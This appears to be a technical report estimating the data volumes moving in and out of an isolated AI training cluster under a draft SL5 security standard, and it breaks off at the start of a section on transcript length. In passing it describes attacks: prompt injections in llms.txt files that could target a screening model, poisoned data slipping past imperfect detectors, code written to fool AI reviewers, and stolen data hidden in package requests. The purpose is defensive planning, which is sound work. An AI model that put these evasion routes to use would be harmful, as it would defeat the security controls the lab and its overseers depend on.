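A lab that extracts text from web pages outside the boundary imports about a fifteenth as much data as one that imports the compressed raw pages. But developers do improve their extraction and filtering tools, and a lab with only the old filtered text would have to import the originals to apply the new tools to them. For GLM-5, the team added one classifier that found good pages its standard classifiers had missed and another that picked out useful knowledge from pages of medium to low quality. The team also improved the software that extracts text from web pages, books and papers.

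A lab also wants to keep its filtering recipes secret, and running them outside the cluster exposes them to attackers who could steal or alter them.

The cluster could store the raw data without much difficulty, but screening it would be harder. Common Crawl's twelve releases from November 2025 to October 2026 total about 4.8 petabytes uncompressed. At August's compression ratio, they would take up 1.1 petabytes, or 38 of the assumed drives. Everything has to pass screening before it enters, and the uncompressed data is 40 times the size of the training corpus. Much of it is page layout and scripts, which the model will never train on but which could contain malicious code.

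For web data, the best compromise is probably to keep the raw archive in the staging area, where the lab controls it but the internal systems cannot reach it. The lab can run new filters there and bring in only the resulting text. The filters would be less well protected there than inside, and the lab would have to send each one out to the staging area. Sending a 1-gigabyte classifier from a system behind the outbound limit would use almost a fifth of a day's allowance, which seems acceptable for a filter that changes a few times a year. The same arrangement would work for video, with the full-quality originals in staging and smaller copies inside.

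### Screening may set the pace

The SL5 draft requires outside data to wait in staging for screening. This rule covers anything a model might read, including training data, evaluation questions, prompts and configuration files. It applies to text, code, images, audio and video, whatever the lab plans to use them for. Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to set stricter thresholds for riskier data, such as training data. Human reviewers receive anything a detector flags, cannot process or cannot judge clearly.

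Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which websites publish for AI systems to read, and found that a few contained prompt injections, text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Such text can also target the screening system if that system is a language model.

No one can yet reliably detect poisoned data, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. They also leave open how to certify a detector. Even a high detection rate may not be enough. If an attacker plants 1,000 poisoned documents and the detector catches 99% of them, ten still enter, and the lab does not know which ones. Screening lowers the risk, but a lab cannot assume that screened data is safe.

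Even imperfect screening takes a lot of computing. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. For a detector with 8 billion parameters, on accelerators that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second (both assumptions), the 30-trillion-token corpus requires

**2 × 8 billion × 30 trillion ÷ 400 trillion per second ≈ 13,900 accelerator-days**

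That would keep about 460 accelerators busy for 30 days. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could deliver the same text in 27 hours, but processing it as it arrived would take around 12,500 accelerators. These accelerators would have to be in the staging area, outside the cluster. A detector that used 49 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, would need about 2,800 accelerators for the same 30 days.

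The video files are 83 times larger than the text corpus but may take less computation to screen. If we assume that the detector looks at one frame per second and that each frame is 256 tokens, 10 million hours of video come to 9.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the text corpus. About 140 accelerators could screen them in a month. However, an attacker who knew about the sampling could hide something in the skipped frames, and checking all 30 frames per second would take about 4,300 accelerators.

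Human review could be slower still. At 1,000 tokens per document, the text corpus has 30 billion documents. If the detector flags one in 10,000 and a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged document, reviewing all 3 million takes 100,000 hours, or a month's work for nearly 600 people. If it flags one in 1,000, the lab needs almost 6,000 reviewers to finish in a month, six times the reference cluster's research staff.

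The lab can avoid most of this work by reviewing a sample of the flagged documents and discarding the rest. If one document in 10,000 is flagged, it would lose 0.01% of its text. But the loss would probably not be random. A detector for attacks on AI systems is likely to flag honest writing about such attacks too, and the lab may want its models to learn from that writing.

The monthly refresh is easier to handle. The extracted text of one crawl contains about 4.8 trillion tokens, assuming it expands to three times its compressed size. Screening it within a month would occupy about 75 accelerators and, if one document in 10,000 were flagged, require about 95 full-time reviewers. Screening only new pages would cut both numbers by about two thirds.

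The SL5 draft calls for a record of which detector version checked each piece of data, so that the lab can rescan data already in the cluster when detection improves significantly. Rescanning the text corpus needs no new transfer, but it takes another 13,900 accelerator-days with a detector of the same size. If the scan finds poisoned documents, any model already trained on them may have to be retrained.

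## How much code and software must enter?

Software enters an isolated cluster in much smaller amounts than training data, but far more often. A researcher may change a program twenty times in a day, and every change has to cross the boundary if the researcher works outside it. As with datasets, the outbound limit does not apply to this traffic.

### Source code and settings

A lab's own code takes up little space. Even a codebase on the scale Nevo describes would come to only 80 gigabytes, assuming 2 billion lines at 40 bytes each. After the first load, only changes have to enter. If each of the reference cluster's 1,000 researchers sends 20 changes of 20 kilobytes each per day, the daily total is 400 megabytes.

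Many experiments need no new code. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which an AI agent looks for faster ways to run a training job. For each trial, a script copies the existing job and changes only the settings under test. If each list of changed settings takes 1 kilobyte, the lists for a million trials would total 1 gigabyte.

### Container images and their layers

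A training program also needs the right versions of many other programs, so labs package it with them in a container image. NVIDIA lists its PyTorch image, a common starting point for training on its accelerators, at 10.02 gigabytes compressed as of October 2026. *Bounded-Memory Parallel Image Pulling for Large Container Images* (Vellore Rajakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports compressed sizes of about 10 to 52 gigabytes for nine public AI images.

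After a small code change, only part of the image needs to be sent again. An image is a stack of compressed layers plus a manifest, a short file that lists them. One layer might hold the operating system, another the accelerator libraries and another the lab's own code. Each layer's name is its digest, a fingerprint computed from its bytes, so changing the contents changes the name. A machine that needs a new version of an image reads the manifest, checks which layers it already has and fetches only the others.

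Suppose a lab builds a 20-gigabyte image 500 times a day, and each build changes only a 50-megabyte layer containing the lab's code:

**Whole images: 500 × 20 GB = 10 TB a day**

**Changed layers only: 500 × 50 MB = 25 GB a day**

Sending only the changed layers cuts the average rate from about 930 megabits per second to 2.3.

A real lab might save less. In *ML in a Box*, Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) studied 1,993 Dockerfiles (the recipes for building images) from open-source machine learning projects. The training images they could build had a median size of 17.25 gigabytes, so the example's 20 gigabytes is realistic. But the typical layer of copied files, such as code, models and data, was 173 megabytes in training images, more than three times the size in the example.

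The order of the layers matters even more. When one step of a recipe changes, the build software repeats that step and every step after it. The repeated steps often produce slightly different bytes, if only because of new timestamps, so the resulting layers have new digests. Jebari and colleagues estimated that a typical change to the copied files forced the software to redo about 70% of the build work. They inferred this from the order and type of the steps and did not measure bytes, but if 70% of the bytes changed too, most of the saving would disappear.

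| What crosses for each build | Size | 500 builds a day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 20 GB | 10 TB | 930 Mbit/s |
| 70% of the image, after an early layer changes | 14 GB | 7 TB | 650 Mbit/s |
| One layer of the median size for copied files | 173 MB | 87 GB | 8 Mbit/s |
| One small layer of code | 50 MB | 25 GB | 2.3 Mbit/s |

A lab can stay near the bottom of the table by copying its code into container images last, after the large libraries, and by keeping datasets and model weights out of the images. Jebari and colleagues found projects that had removed data or weights from their images and instead loaded them when the container started.

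### One copy for the whole cluster

Layers save nothing if every machine fetches its own copy across the boundary. With eight accelerators per server, the reference cluster has 12,500 servers. If each fetched the same 20-gigabyte image from outside, 250 terabytes would cross the boundary, whereas with a store inside the cluster the image crosses only once.

The best published measurements of this effect come from Chen and colleagues, who developed the model Thomson by updating Qwen3.5-397B. Their main file store was with one cloud provider and their accelerators were with another. A cache in the accelerator cluster kept a copy of each file after its first use. They compared the amount of data moved from February to August 2026 with an estimate of how much would have moved if every worker in every job had fetched its own copy.

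| Month of operation | Estimate without the cache | Actually transferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (partial) | 5.7 TB | 0.5 TB | 10 |
| 2 | 4,190 TB | 22.0 TB | 190 |
| 3 | 2,560 TB | 64.8 TB | 39 |
| 4 | 2,870 TB | 76.6 TB | 37 |
| 5 | 4,060 TB | 58.9 TB | 69 |
| 6 | 1,830 TB | 39.2 TB | 47 |
| 7 (partial) | 605 TB | 16.5 TB | 37 |
| **Total** | **16,130 TB** | **278.7 TB** | **58** |

Chen and colleagues call these transfers "egress" because the data left the cloud store, which the provider charges for, but all of it entered the accelerator cluster. The data consisted of models and datasets, including checkpoints and tokenized text. Chen and colleagues do not mention source code or container images, so the table shows how well a cache works but can't be used to estimate how much software a lab needs.

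The volumes also would not carry over directly to an isolated cluster. Chen and colleagues kept the authoritative copy of every model in the cloud store, so new checkpoints presumably had to leave the accelerator cluster. An isolated cluster would have to keep that store inside, so its own checkpoints would not cross the boundary in either direction.

The Thomson team never had more than 368 accelerators. The reference cluster has about 270 times as many, but its inbound traffic need not be 270 times larger. If the cluster caches files, the volume depends on how many different files it uses. Without a cache, the volume also grows with the number of machines and jobs.

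### Packages, drivers and patches

Most AI software depends on packages that other people wrote. The main public collection of Python packages is the Python Package Index (PyPI). Assuming a complete copy takes up 40 terabytes, it would take under four days to transfer in at 1 gigabit per second and would fit on two 30-terabyte drives. New releases might add 1 terabyte a month, which is also an assumption.

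The accelerator software changes often too. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04* includes version 13.2.1 of CUDA, the company's software for programming its accelerators, and *PyTorch Release 26.06*, two releases later, includes version 13.3.0. An update like this replaces some of the lowest and largest layers, so every image built on them has to be rebuilt. A lab that maintained 50 images of 20 gigabytes each and replaced them all every month would bring in 1 terabyte a month.

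A new CUDA version may also need a new driver, the program through which the operating system controls the accelerator. Accelerators, network cards and motherboards also have firmware, software stored in the device. If the cluster contains ten types of device and each type needs 2 gigabytes of drivers and firmware a month, the total is 20 gigabytes a month. Security patches for operating systems and other programs add another 60 gigabytes a month, assuming 2 gigabytes a day.

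These files are small, but the lab has little control over some of them. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft requires the accelerators in a Weight Enclave to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker fully controls the server. The lab therefore cannot repair faulty firmware itself and has to wait for the manufacturer's corrected version, which it must import unchanged.

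### Open-weight models as tools

Labs also use other developers' models to generate data, grade answers and serve as a comparison. For one set of safety tests, the Thomson team had the open-weight model GLM-5.2 write many of the prompts and grade the responses. While training the smaller Thomson model by reinforcement learning, the team set aside 32 accelerators for judge models.

These files are large, but each has to enter only once. Ten models averaging 1 terabyte would take up 10 terabytes, and adding two a month would bring in another 2 terabytes monthly. The SL5 draft lets lower-risk models run in the outer network, but for a judge model there to grade a protected model's answers, those answers would have to leave the enclave and count against the outbound limit. If the judge runs inside the enclave, its terabyte of files has to enter once, and only the scores have to leave.

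### Task environments for reinforcement learning

The largest software flow is probably the packaged task environments that models practise in. A typical coding environment contains a software project with a known bug, the packages the project depends on, and tests that check whether the model has fixed the bug.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek runs such environments. In one week in early 2026, the platform used about 156,000 task-specific workspaces and more than 11,000 base images, which together took up 134 terabytes. That is slightly more than the reference cluster's entire text corpus.

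Published sets of coding tasks vary widely in size. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, compare four of them:

| Collection | Tasks | Disk size | Size per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 605 GB | 1.2 GB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 295 GB | 5.9 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | 100 GB | 1.7 MB |
| DeepSeek's platform, one week | 156,000 workspaces | 134 TB | 0.9 GB |

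The difference arises mainly because SWE-Gym has a separate image for every task. SWE-smith uses language models to add bugs to 128 existing projects, so hundreds of its tasks can share one image. A lab could import those projects and create the bugs inside the cluster.

Storing a separate image for each software environment can take tens of terabytes. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports using about 9,900 environments from three public sources to develop a single coding model. Image size also depends on how the images are built. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), seven automated methods tried to package the same 200 projects, and their average image sizes ranged from 1 to 4.1 gigabytes. At those sizes, 9,900 images that shared no data would take up between 10 and 41 terabytes. Some of that space is wasted. The paper's own method averaged 3.3 gigabytes, partly because it seldom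 deleted installation files it no longer needed.

Building images in layers helps here too. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) describes images with three levels: a shared operating system at the bottom, the project's packages in the middle and the individual task on top. DeepSeek goes further and stores the operating system, the workspace and the agent's tools as independent layers, which its platform combines when a task starts. A new version of a tool then enters as a single layer, and the workspaces that use it don't change.

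Yuan and colleagues replace full images with a private directory and a small set of Python packages for each task, which cuts SWE-smith from 295 gigabytes to 13.5 and SWE-bench Verified from 605 to 89. The method suits ordinary Python projects better than tasks that need a special operating system or complicated setup. They trained only on the roughly 20,000 SWE-smith tasks that worked with default installation commands.

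### The total

The next table applies these figures to the reference cluster. It uses the volume of DeepSeek's environments for one week as the first load and assumes that the lab replaces a tenth of them each month. The monthly figure for images covers the 50 replacements and the changed layers from 500 builds a day.

| Type of software | First load | New data per month |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own code | 0.08 TB | 0.01 TB |
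| Container images for training | 1 TB | 1.75 TB |
| Python packages | 40 TB | 1 TB |
| Drivers, firmware and security patches | 0.1 TB | 0.08 TB |
| Open-weight models | 10 TB | 2 TB |
| Task environments | 134 TB | 13 TB |
| **Total** | **185 TB** | **18 TB** |

The first load would take 30 days at 570 megabits per second, and the monthly updates need an average of 55 megabits per second. Even if the estimate for task environments is ten times too low, the monthly total would be about 135 terabytes, roughly half the estimate for refreshing the datasets. The volume of software is therefore unlikely to hold up research, though approving the software could take much longer than transferring it.

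### Testing and signing code before it runs near the weights

For Weight Enclaves, the SL5 draft allows only software that is on an approved list and has been tested and signed. The tests must match the threat from a state attacker, and the signature shows that the lab approved exactly those bytes. A signature adds at most a few kilobytes, so the rule's main drawback is delay.

If all 500 daily builds were meant for the enclave, reviewing each one for half an hour would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working full time. Language models could do some of this, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to fool an AI reviewer. Layers reduce the amount of new code to read, but the tests must still run on the complete image because a new layer can change how the old ones behave.

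The rule covers even the small compiled programs that each perform one operation of a model's calculation. PyTorch can create such programs while a job is running, but under this rule they would presumably have to be created before signing. Approving each operation separately is not enough, because an attacker who controls the server could run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the accelerator's firmware check the order, or combining operations into larger programs that the lab has verified as a whole.

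A lab could avoid many reviews by approving a program once and letting researchers change its settings within fixed limits. But settings can have unexpected effects. Fan and colleagues describe an option that appears to affect only communication between accelerators but also lowers the precision with which they add up gradients. Amazon's system therefore compares all the settings that take effect, including any that another setting changed. It blocks changes known to alter what the model learns, allows those known to be safe, and lets unknown ones proceed to a short test run. A Weight Enclave would need to hold unknown changes for review, because even a short run has access to the weights.

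Because the outer network has looser rules, researchers and AI agents can find most of their mistakes there with a small or less sensitive model and submit only the final version for signing.

### Mirror in advance or fetch on request?

A lab can import a mirror, which is a complete copy of a package collection, or fetch each package when someone needs it. DeepSeek's platform supports fetching and lets a user give one task environment access to PyPI, the Python collection, but not to the JavaScript equivalent.

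Fetching packages on request brings in less data, but every request has to leave the cluster. At 1 kilobyte each, 100,000 requests a day would use 100 megabytes, or about 2% of the one-year outbound limit. More seriously, the package names could reveal what the lab is working on, and an attacker inside the cluster could hide stolen data in the requests. A mirror avoids both problems, but it also brings in many packages that nobody will use, some of them malicious, so the lab should still control which ones its systems can install.

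A partial mirror would cover most needs but not all. Huang and colleagues found that 30 terabytes of deduplicated image files were enough for 70% of DeepSeek's container tasks, while the rest needed other files. Chen and colleagues report that a cache of legal documents used during training answered 98.2% of 329,389 lookups over a 125-step test, but 5,763 still had to go to a service outside the cluster. In an isolated cluster, comparable requests for software would fail or wait for the next delivery. A full mirror of Python packages, at an assumed 40 terabytes, is small enough that a lab has little reason to risk this.

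Task environments are a harder case because they are larger and each one is used less. DeepSeek's sampled images ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 gigabytes, and the tasks read only 4% to 13% of the data in them. Its platform therefore loads files from central storage only when a task opens them. Doing the same across the boundary would require an outbound request for each missing piece and a security check in the middle of a task. An isolated cluster would do better to import whole environments and load them piece by piece internally.

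### Build inside or outside?

A lab can build its images outside the boundary and send in finished layers, or send in source code and build the images inside with packages from its mirror. For the lab's own code, the finished layers come to 25 gigabytes a day and the source code to 0.4. Source code is also easier to inspect than compiled programs, and a build machine inside the boundary is harder for attackers to reach.

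Building images takes little hardware. Jebari and colleagues measured a median build time of 14.6 minutes for training images on an ordinary workstation, so about five such machines could handle 500 builds a day. Failed builds are a bigger concern, since 59% of the 1,803 Dockerfiles they tried to build failed. Many of these public projects had probably been maintained less carefully than a lab's own recipes, but the researchers were not working behind an air gap. Behind one, a recipe that needs a file missing from the mirror will fail until someone imports that file.

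The SL5 layout suggests using both methods. The lab can build software in the outer network, which has a mirror and room for compilers and test machines, and send only the changed, signed layers into the Weight Enclave. Building in the enclave would reduce traffic slightly more, but the draft calls for as little software there as possible, and a compiler could help an attacker create new programs next to the weights.

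## How much monitoring data must leave, from metrics to researchers' screens?

Datasets and software mostly enter the cluster, but monitoring data leaves it, so the outbound limit applies to monitoring data. The reference cluster would generate terabytes of routine measurements a day, or petabytes if it recorded every operation on every accelerator. An outbound limit that would make stealing the weights take a year allows 5.5 gigabytes a day.

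### What people watch during training

Researchers look first at the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data, and at the gradient norm, the overall size of the corrections to the weights. A sudden jump in either may mean the run is becoming unstable. Researchers outside the boundary need curves of both to decide whether to stop the run, change its settings or let it continue.

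Per-layer statistics describe each layer of the model separately, for example the size of its activations. Assuming 100 layers and 100 statistics per layer, a run produces 10,000 time series. Researchers mostly need them after a headline curve has gone wrong, so the lab can store them inside the cluster and send out only the few that someone requests.

Operators use hardware telemetry to find overheating accelerators, failing memory and worn-out fans. A chip supplier may also want some of it after a fault, but telemetry can reveal what kind of work a lab is doing. *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics* (Shin, Osborne and colleagues) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American supercomputing centre, uses a neural network to group computing jobs by their pattern of power use. Before the laboratory releases operational data, its security staff check it for details that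 could identify projects or users.

Text logs are the messages that programs write as they run, such as a note that a file has loaded or a connection has failed. When a run stops unexpectedly, an engineer usually reads the last few hundred lines of the log first. A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed. A profiler trace is a timeline of the operations on an accelerator, which engineers use to find out why a run is slow.

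### Raw volumes

Suppose that each accelerator reports 100 counters every second, at 8 bytes each:

**100,000 accelerators × 100 counters × 8 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 6.9 terabytes a day**

Suppose also that each run records its 10,000 series every 10 seconds, with 8 bytes for each value and 8 for the time:

**1,000 runs × 10,000 series × 16 bytes × 8,640 readings = 1.4 terabytes a day**

The total is 8.3 terabytes a day, more than four times the size of the weights. A link fast enough to carry that much data could send out a full copy of the weights in under six hours.

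Oak Ridge's figures provide a check on the hardware estimate. According to *HPDR* (2025), a paper on compressing scientific data, the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer has 9,408 servers with four accelerators each. Shin and colleagues report about 537 gigabytes of power and temperature readings a day. That is about 14 megabytes per accelerator a day, or 1.4 terabytes for 100,000 accelerators. The estimate of 6.9 terabytes is almost five times higher, but its 100 counters would also cover measurements such as memory errors and network traffic.

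The volume of monitoring data depends heavily on the format of the readings. *STREAM*, by Adamson, Osborne and colleagues, gives message counts and data rates for the same laboratory's telemetry system, which work out to about 105 bytes per sensor message on Frontier, presumably because each message must also identify the machine and the sensor. On Summit, an older Oak Ridge machine, lossless compression reduced 460,000 readings per second to 1 megabyte per second, or about 2 bytes per reading, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). At that size, the reference cluster's hardware counters would produce 1.9 terabytes a day instead of 6.9.

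The estimate leaves out storage systems, which produce about 3.3 of the 4.2 to 4.5 terabytes of telemetry that the whole Oak Ridge centre handles each day. Much of the storage data records individual requests to the file system, which hardly anyone outside a cluster would need. For planning, Adamson and colleagues use a total of 20 petabytes over five years, which would roughly fill a 1-gigabit-per-second link for that period.

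AI labs' logging systems are harder to compare. OpenAI processes more than 9 petabytes of logs a day, according to *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation case study based on an OpenAI engineer's account. This is over a thousand times the reference cluster's 8.3 terabytes of metrics, but it includes logs from ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, and some programs had been sending their logs to two places. ClickHouse (2025), which supplies the database that holds the logs, reports that log volume rose 50% overnight when OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o. Customer traffic therefore probably accounts for much of the total.

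Neither source gives the share that comes from research. If a cluster like the reference cluster produced 1% of OpenAI's logs, it would produce 90 terabytes a day. The logs from Frontier's management software, scaled to the reference cluster's 12,500 servers, would total only 0.4 terabytes. The range is wide partly because log volume depends on how much programmers choose to print.

The reference cluster's roughly 20 million metric series may be a modest number. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Observability* mentions "billions of time series metrics" across the company's whole fleet.

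### Profiler traces and crash dumps

Small faults can waste a lot of computing time without stopping a run. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4,096-accelerator job at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, that lost 7% of its computing time to slowdowns. On the reference cluster, the same loss would equal 7,000 idle accelerators. To find the cause, engineers often need to see how long each operation took on each accelerator.

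Recording all of this produces far more data than the metrics do. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the output of a full profiler at about 100 megabytes per second for each accelerator. For the reference cluster, that would be 10 terabytes per second, or five times the size of the weights every second. In *Flare* (2025), profiling one training step of a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 accelerators produced a 5.5-gigabyte file, as much as the one-year limit allows per day. Compression reduced it to 451 megabytes.

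Tencent built a lighter system that can run all the time. Zhou and colleagues measured how much data it produces per accelerator in each training step. The table scales this up to the reference cluster, using their example rate of 15 steps a minute.

| Form of the data | Per accelerator, per step | Reference cluster, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 10.6 MB | 23 PB |
| Trace for storage | 443 KB | 960 TB |
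| Summary for live charts and alarms | 18.7 KB | 40 TB |

The summaries are more than 500 times smaller than the raw records but still about 7,000 times too large for the one-year limit. Tencent designed them to make comparisons across the cluster practical, not to limit how much data leaves it. An isolated cluster would have to make those comparisons inside and send out only the results.

Crash dumps contain whatever was in memory. A server in the Frontier supercomputer has 512 gigabytes each of accelerator memory and ordinary memory, so a complete dump could reach a terabyte. In an isolated cluster, the dump could include part of the model, so the lab would have to keep it inside even if it fit within the outbound limit. An engineer outside can often start with the stack trace, a few kilobytes of text listing the functions that were running when the program failed.

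Some profiler traces carry the same risk. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) distinguishes timing traces, which record when operations ran, from full traces, which also contain the numbers that accelerators exchanged. In tests on 8 to 64 accelerators, recording timing traces slowed training by less than 4%, and the traces held enough information to replay the run's structure and timing. A lab could therefore export selected timing traces and keep full traces inside.

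### A reduced set

A researcher who is following a run rarely needs all 10,000 series. Suppose that 100 headline series per run leave the cluster once a minute:

**1,000 runs × 100 series × 16 bytes × 1,440 minutes = 2.3 gigabytes a day**

This is 600 times less than the full set, but it would still use 42% of the one-year limit. The lab can shrink it further without losing anything visible on a chart. Readings sent on a fixed schedule need no timestamps, and 4 bytes per value are precise enough. These changes reduce the total to 0.58 gigabytes.

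People outside may need other data too. The next table assumes that:

- each researcher requests five extra series of 10,000 points a day;
- operators outside the boundary receive ten readings per server every minute;
- each run sends 100 kilobytes of log excerpts a day;
- engineers export one set of traces a day, covering eight accelerators for ten minutes;
- the cluster sends 1,000 alerts and 1,000 stack traces a day, at 10 kilobytes each.

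| Exported data | GB per day at 16 bytes per value | GB per day at 4 bytes per value |
|---|---|---|
| Headline series | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| Extra series on request | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Server readings for operators | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| Log excerpts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Selected traces | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alerts and stack traces | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **6.6** | **2.1** |

At 16 bytes per value, monitoring alone would exceed the one-year limit. At 4 bytes, it would use almost two fifths of the limit, or about a quarter if the operators work inside the boundary.

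Oak Ridge makes even larger reductions. Shin and colleagues describe barely processed data that grows by about 1 terabyte a day and finished results that grow by about 10 megabytes a day. The finished results include charts and data that staff have prepared for a particular analysis after deciding what matters.

The lab should also export a fixed list of series on a fixed schedule rather than a fixed percentage of whatever its programs record, because the exports would otherwise grow with the recorded volume. ClickHouse reports that OpenAI's log volume was growing by more than 20% a month in 2025, which would multiply it by about nine in a year. A fixed list and schedule also make unusual traffic easier to notice, which would help with the bandwidth accounting and traffic analysis that Thiergart and colleagues recommend alongside the hard cap.

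### What reduction can hide

A lab can choose well which monitoring data to export for faults it has seen before, but a new fault may show up only in data that stayed inside the cluster or that nobody kept.

**Sampling** keeps some readings and discards the rest. Zhou and colleagues describe a job in which a calculation that normally took 0.1 to 0.16 seconds occasionally took 6.3 seconds. One reading a minute would have about a one in ten chance of catching such a stall. Guan and colleagues report that some hardware faults come in bursts shorter than a millisecond, so even monitors that read every second can miss them. OpenAI samples its logs under rules that engineers can adjust, and a lab could likewise raise the rate when something looks wrong, but it could not recover the lines it had already discarded.

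**Aggregation** replaces many readings with a summary, which can hide a single slow accelerator. If one accelerator in 100,000 runs at half speed, the average speed falls by only 0.0005%. Adding the highest and lowest values helps, and Tencent's summaries include the median and the 99th percentile for each group of similar operations. But in a training run, fast accelerators wait for slow ones, so their total times can look alike. In one Tencent job with about 4,000 accelerators, one took 173 milliseconds for a calculation that took comparable accelerators about 92. All of them then had to wait at the end of the step, and their total times were nearly identical.

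**Sending only alerts** needs the least bandwidth, but it works only if the software recognises the problem. None of Tencent's three automatic detectors flagged that slow accelerator, partly because the job's images varied in shape and calculation times normally differed by a factor of two or three. An engineer found it by looking through charts of individual accelerators, and would have had no reason to look if alerts were the only data received.

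Alerts can also point to the wrong cause. In a training job on about 10,000 accelerators, a monitor reported that a server's network port was down, and the operations team scheduled a network repair. Detailed traces showed that the delay was in calculations that did not use the network. Training returned to normal speed after the team replaced the affected servers.

Guan and colleagues found that ordinary, coarse monitoring identified the cause of only 29.6% of performance problems over nine months on Alibaba's clusters, which had about 100,000 accelerators. Another 63% required offline experiments, and 7.4% remained unexplained. Reproducing a problem offline took days to months, and engineers often had to use a similar public model because the customer's code was confidential. A chip supplier trying to help an isolated lab would be in much the same position.

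**Keeping the full records inside** avoids most of these losses, as long as someone can search them there. A month of the reference cluster's metrics would fill about 250 terabytes, roughly as much as a month's dataset refresh. Traces are too large to keep for long, but recent records may be enough for most purposes. ClickHouse reports that about 80% of searches in OpenAI's logs involve only the last two days.

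Engineers outside could then send in a question and receive a short answer. Alibaba's system shows how this might work. When a run slows by more than 5%, the system profiles every accelerator for about 20 seconds and condenses roughly 3 gigabytes of data from each into 30 kilobytes. For 100,000 accelerators, the condensed data would still come to 3 gigabytes, so the comparison between accelerators would also have to run inside the boundary. The system's final output is a short list of operations that behaved abnormally and the accelerators involved. Alibaba used the system to find the cause of 78 of 80 serious problems that its existing tools had failed to explain.

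AI models could do some of this work. Zhou and colleagues are testing agents that examine the monitoring data and write diagnostic reports. In their early experience, the agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes. If the agents ran inside the boundary, they could read the full records, and only their reports would have to leave.

### Researchers' screens

Researchers outside could also use remote desktops. Their programs and files would then stay in the cluster, and only the picture on the screen would leave. This may sound economical, but a moving picture takes far more data than the numbers and text it shows. At an assumed 5 megabits per second for each screen,

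**1,000 researchers × 5 megabits per second × 8 hours = 18 terabytes a day**

That equals nine copies of the weights. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 0.7 megabytes of text, so the whole research staff could read about 0.7 gigabytes a day, and the screens would send 25,000 times as much. Even at half a megabit per second each, they would send 1.8 terabytes a day. To stay within the one-year limit, each screen would have to be limited to 1.5 kilobits per second.

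The table compares this with other ways of working, again for 1,000 researchers. The image and text sizes are assumptions.

| Way of working | What leaves | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Remote desktop | 5 Mbit/s for 8 hours | 18 TB |
| Dashboard drawn inside | a 200 KB picture every minute for 8 hours | 96 GB |
| Text terminal | a screen of 10,000 characters every minute for 8 hours | 4.8 GB |
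| Dashboard drawn outside | 100 series per run, at 4 bytes per value | 0.58 GB |
| Desk inside the boundary | nothing | 0 |

A text terminal uses little data if a person reads everything that appears, and compression would reduce the volume further. But one careless command can print a huge log file in seconds, so terminals would need a limit for each user. Otherwise, one researcher could use up everyone's allowance.

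Drawing dashboards outside the cluster is more efficient because the metrics leave only once, however many people view the charts. A lab could do this in the access zone, which already provides data visualisation in scientific supercomputers, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The main drawback is that researchers who want to zoom in must request any detail that has not left the cluster and wait for it.

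If the cluster has only one boundary, researchers can sit inside it and no screen images need to cross. In the SL5 draft's two-zone layout, a researcher in the outer zone who used a remote desktop on a machine inside a Weight Enclave would still bring screen images across the inner boundary. The lab should therefore export the metrics from the enclave and draw the charts in the outer zone, so that about 2.1 gigabytes of monitoring data would cross the inner boundary each day instead of 18 terabytes of screen images.

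## How large are evaluation results and sample outputs?

Monitoring data can show that a training run is healthy, but researchers need evaluations to find out what the model has learned to do. In an evaluation, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and a program, a person or another model grades the results. The record of one evaluation can range from a few kilobytes to many terabytes, depending on how much detail the lab keeps.

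### Four levels of detail

The shortest record is a score, such as the share of tasks the model solved. Chen and colleagues compare Thomson with nine other models on 25 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and all those scores would fit in about 2 kilobytes. Per-task results add a line for each task that records, for example, whether the model passed and how many tokens it used. Transcripts contain the full text of every attempt. The most detailed record also includes the model's activations for each token.

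Assume that the reference cluster's test suite has 100,000 tasks, with 100 bytes of results and an average of 20,000 tokens of transcript for each:

**100,000 tasks × 100 bytes = 10 megabytes of per-task results**

**100,000 tasks × 20,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 8 gigabytes of transcripts**

Labs also test models during training, so the last column assumes that the lab runs the full suite on 20 checkpoints a week.

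| Level of detail | Assumed content | One checkpoint | 20 checkpoints a week, average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100 scores of 20 bytes | 2 KB | 6 KB |
| Per-task results | 100 bytes per task | 10 MB | 29 MB |
| Transcripts | 20,000 tokens per task | 8 GB | 23 GB |
| Activations from one layer | 10,000 values per token, 2 bytes each | 40 TB | 114 TB |

Per-task results would use 0.5% of the 5.5 gigabytes a day that the one-year limit allows, so a lab has little reason to export anything less detailed. The transcripts would need more than four times the limit, and would still exceed it if compressed to a third of their size.

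### How long real transcripts are

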